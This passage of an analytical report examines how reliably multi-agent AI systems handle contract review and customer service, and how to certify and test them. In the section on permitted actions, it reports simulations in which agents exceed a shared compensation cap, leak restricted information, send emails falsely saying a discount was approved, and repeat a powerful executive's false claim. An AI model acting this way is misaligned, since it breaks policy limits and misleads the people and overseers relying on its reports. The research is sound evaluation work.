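If one mistake by any agent spoils the review, and the agents' mistakes are independent, their reliabilities multiply. Three agents that are each right 85 percent of the time produce a correct review about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). For a chain of five to be right 90 percent of the time, each agent must be right about 98 percent of the time. Five agents with Agent B's score of 91 percent would be right only 62 percent of the time.

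Uncertainty in the scores grows along the chain too. An agent that gets 196 of 200 test clauses right has a 95 percent confidence interval from 95.0 to 99.2 percent. Five agents at the bottom of that range would produce a correct review 77 percent of the time, and five at the top would do so 96 percent of the time.

Checks between the steps help. If an agent has reliability r and a check catches a share v of its errors, Mittal's formula for the reliability of that step is:

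r′ = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

If r is 85 percent and a check catches half of the errors, r′ is 92.5 percent, and a chain of three such steps is right 79 percent of the time. For the chain to be right 90 percent of the time, each check would have to catch 77 percent of the errors. The formula assumes somebody corrects every error the check catches and the check never spoils a correct result.

The agents' mistakes may not be independent, since one badly drafted contract can confuse all three. For that case Mittal uses Boole's inequality, which says that a chain's chance of failing is at most the sum of its steps' chances of failing. Without checks, a chain of three agents that are each right 85 percent of the time fails at most 45 percent of the time, so it is right at least 55 percent of the time. With checks that catch half of the errors, it is right at least 77.5 percent of the time. If the three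 unchecked agents always failed on the same contracts, the chain would be right 85 percent of the time.

From the three credentials, the firm can therefore conclude only that the unchecked chain is right between 55 and 85 percent of the time. Even that range depends on each agent doing as well on the previous agent's output as it did on the laboratory's clauses.

### Votes among agents that make the same mistakes

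The firm could instead send the same clause to three agents, ask each who indemnifies whom, and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three agents are right 61.4 percent of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, or 32.5 percent, so the majority is right about 94 percent of the time. If the agents always fail on the same clauses, the majority is right only 85 percent of the time, and the firm gains nothing by paying for the two extra agents. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect in a chain, where they increase reliability.

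Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each agent is still right 85 percent of the time, but 10 percent of clauses mislead all three agents, and the agents' other mistakes are independent. The majority is then right only 89 percent of the time.

Recent measurements show that language models share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a client cannot tell which one.

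The majority vote scored almost ten points above the models' average of 74.6 percent, so a client that didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is therefore too strong. Still, a vote among 15 independent models with the same average would have reached about 98 percent. Some of the models' shared mistakes came from the test itself, since a few of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models hadn't received.

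*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, rather than the 67 percent expected with independent errors.

### Why the credential should name the base model

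Agents from three companies can all run on the same model, and an agent card doesn't show this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer in 97 percent of those cases. If each credential names its agent's base model, the firm can avoid choosing three voters that run on the same one.

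Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. A firm that admits only agents with high scores may therefore end up with a group whose members tend to get the same things wrong.

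It would be better to measure the overlap directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes one method. Two models answer every question five times, and the researchers pair each answer from one model with each answer from the other and count the pairs with the same wrong answer. A laboratory that tests many agents on the same 200 clauses already has most of the data it needs. If two agents each fail on 18 clauses, they would share one or two failures by chance. If they share 13, the firm gains little by using one to check the other. The laboratory could publish the number of shared failures even if both providers keep their models secret.

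### Permitted actions that break a shared rule

A group of agents can fail without any of them making a mistake that a test of one agent would normally count. Ma and colleagues, who ran the experiment on assigning a contract to a reviewer, also simulated a customer service department. Five agents with different roles dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter.

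In 47 of 60 runs (78 percent), the agents broke the $40 cap through payments that were each within the $20 limit. In one run, payments of $15, $20 and $5 had already reached the cap when the billing agent read the total and paid another $10. The service recovery agent then read the new total and paid $15. All ten models that Ma and colleagues tested broke the cap in at least a third of their runs.

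The simulation's design made this more likely. The simulated customer asked each agent for money and didn't mention earlier payments. Checking the payment history took time the agents needed to meet their targets, and higher payments raised their satisfaction scores. The cap appeared only in a handbook that agents had to search for, and no program enforced it. The 78 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often real companies would have this problem.

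A laboratory could detect part of the problem by testing a single agent with the handbook and a payment history that already totals $40. In about two-thirds of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it could see the earlier total. But the laboratory would have to know the company's rule in advance, and a general test of customer service wouldn't include it.

Ma and colleagues found other failures between agents, shown here with the results after they changed the workflow's controls.

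| Failure | Runs with the failure | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate payments exceed a shared cap | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| An assistant obtains restricted information from a specialist agent and passes it to an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| An email tells a customer that a discount has been approved or submitted for approval when it hasn't | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
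| A reviewer repeats a powerful vice president's false claim that an outside company caused a breakdown | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |

In the discount workflow, a finance manager's tentative opinion passed through several summaries and records. The first summary dropped the manager's uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases. The law firm could have the same problem if Agent B reported that the supplier "probably" indemnifies the customer and the planning agent left out "probably".

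The reviewers in the vice president's case could do the work when they checked the records. Across all versions of the experiment, reviewers that opened at least one record publicly repeated the false claim in under 1 percent of runs, compared with 88 percent for reviewers that opened none. But they opened fewer records when the claim came from the vice president than when it came from an intern, which a test of how well they read records would not have revealed.

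The repairs look effective, but Ma and colleagues retested each with only one model. Even after twenty runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 percent, by the confidence interval formula given earlier. Audits of the repaired workflows found 30 further problems that the repairs had not targeted.

### When more agents help

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. As *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recounts, they identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They concluded that better models alone would not remove all of these failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more specialised list, which can help a client decide what to monitor. Because the list is drawn only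 from runs that ended in a wrong answer, it can't show how often the same behaviour occurs in successful runs.

A controlled comparison is more useful for deciding whether to add an agent at all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and programming. It tested 260 combinations and gave groups and single agents the same tools, instructions and total computing budget.

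The best result for a group was 80.8 percent above the single agent's score, on financial analysis with a central coordinator. The worst was 70 percent below it, on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. By the researchers' measure, groups whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups whose coordinator checked the work.

Extra agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent was already right more than 45 percent of the time. Agent B is far above that level, so dividing one clause among several agents would probably make the result worse. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the researchers' statistical model explained just 37 percent of the variation in results. The fixed budget also put groups at a disadvantage by leaving each member with less computing, whereas a client could pay for more. Even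 so, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four other studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as the number of agents grew.

### Agents that do well alone and badly together

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated skill at a task from skill at working with a partner. They had 32 models find routes through small mazes under three conditions. In the first, the model saw the whole maze. In the second, it received two copies that each hid about half of the squares but together showed the whole maze. In the third, two instances of the same model each received one of these copies, and they had to exchange messages and agree on every move.

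Nearly all the models did significantly worse with an identical partner than alone. In one run, an agent gave positions as row then column and its partner read them as column then row. Small models distilled from larger ones (trained to imitate them) often lost the most. When different models worked together, the result depended heavily on which one wrote first. Much of the gap closed when a stronger model wrote the opening messages before a weaker one took over.

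Solving a maze is very different from working on a contract, and the agents in the maze had no agreed message format. The separate answer fields suggested earlier could prevent some similar confusion over a contract. But a fixed format can't prevent every misunderstanding, and a solo test doesn't measure how an agent handles the ones that remain.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met. Its standard test is cross-play, which pairs agents that were developed separately. The main experiment by Davidson and colleagues instead used self-play, which pairs an agent with copies of itself.

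Results in cross-play depend heavily on the partners. In a cooking simulation described in *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt to it, 89 percent of the time with adaptive partners that could all prepare every recipe, and 33 percent of the time with adaptive partners whose abilities differed. An open network of specialised agents most resembles the last case. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) also reports large differences between pairings, and between layouts of the same task.

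*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. Older agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) typically did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The study mixed only two models, so it is weak evidence that language models have overcome that problem.

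A laboratory could add cross-play to a credential by keeping a panel of eight partner agents and giving Agent B 25 tasks with each, for a total of 200, the same number as in the ordinary test. The credential would have to identify the panel, just as it identifies the test set, because an easy panel would raise the score. It should also report the overall result rather than rank the partners. If Agent B succeeded on 20 of 25 tasks with one partner, the 95 percent interval for its success rate would run from 61 to 91 percent, which is too wide to tell most pairings apart.

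Agents also hand work to people, such as the lawyer who approves a summary. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether cross-play rankings predict how well agents coordinate with real people. It describes a planned study with 100 participants.

### Credentials for a role

A credential could instead certify an agent for one role in a stated workflow. Agent B's role might be to receive a clause from a planning agent, fill in those fields and mark anything uncertain. The laboratory would run Agent B inside a copy of that workflow, with fixed agents in the other roles, and grade the finished review as well as the summary. It could include unclear clauses to see whether Agent B's notes of uncertainty reach the finished review.

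This would catch many failures at handoffs, but the result applies only to similar workflows. Ma and colleagues found that no model was the safest in every workflow they tested, and that a model's rank in one workflow was only weakly related to its rank in another. An agent would therefore need a separate credential for each role. Clients could share the cost only if they used similar workflows, which is more realistic for routine contract reviews than for work that each firm organises in its own way.

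### Testing the assembled system

The most direct method is to test the whole group again whenever an agent joins or is updated. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls for retesting any agent that has received a software update, because a new model version can change how the whole system behaves.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty agents make 20 × 19 ÷ 2, or 190, pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6, or 1,140, trios. Admitting one more agent adds 20 pairs and 190 trios. Every row of the table except the last is based on 200 tasks per test, which take lawyers 33 hours to grade, as before. The last row is based on 69 complete contract reviews, enough to give the firm a good chance of noticing a fall from 90 to 80 percent, and a lawyer spends two hours grading each.

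| What the firm or laboratory tests | Tests for 20 agents | Lawyers' hours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 20 | 670 | Failures between agents |
| Each agent in its role | 20 | 670 | Failures in a different workflow |
| Each agent with a panel of eight partners | 20 | 670 | A poor match with a partner outside the panel |
| Every pair | 190 | 6,300 | Failures that need three or more agents |
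| Every trio | 1,140 | 38,000 | Failures that need four or more agents |
| The whole system | 1 after each change | 138 each time | Rare failures, and broken rules that nobody checks for |

The firm could skip pairs that never exchange work. If the other agents exchange work only with the planning agent, 19 pairs remain. However, agents can break a shared rule without exchanging a message. In the compensation example, each agent could pay a customer only once, so two agents with a $20 limit could never exceed the $40 cap, and testing every pair would not have revealed the problem.

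Testing the whole system avoids this problem, but the system changes too often to test it after every change. If each of 20 agents changes its model every 90 days on average, the system changes about every four and a half days. Testing it each time would take lawyers about 11,000 hours a year. The firm could reduce this to about 1,700 hours by introducing new agents and updates together once a month. Urgent security fixes couldn't wait a month, so the firm would need a shorter test for those.

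Some shared rules don't require repeated testing of the agents. A shared running total, like the one suggested earlier for unchecked summaries, could enforce the $40 cap with any model, and an engineer would need to test it only once. This isn't possible for a rule such as "don't present an opinion as a decision", which depends on the meaning of the text.

### Screening before group tests

Individual credentials are still the cheapest way to narrow the choice. Suppose the firm needs agents for three jobs and has ten candidates for each, which makes 1,000 possible groups. It can use 30 individual credentials, whose cost it shares with other clients, to pick the best two candidates for each job. That leaves eight groups to test.

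The firm may lose an agent that is mediocre alone but unusually good with partners. Keeping a weak agent is usually worse. If one agent in a chain is right 60 percent of the time, the chain can't be right more often than that, however good the other agents are, unless somebody catches the weak agent's mistakes.
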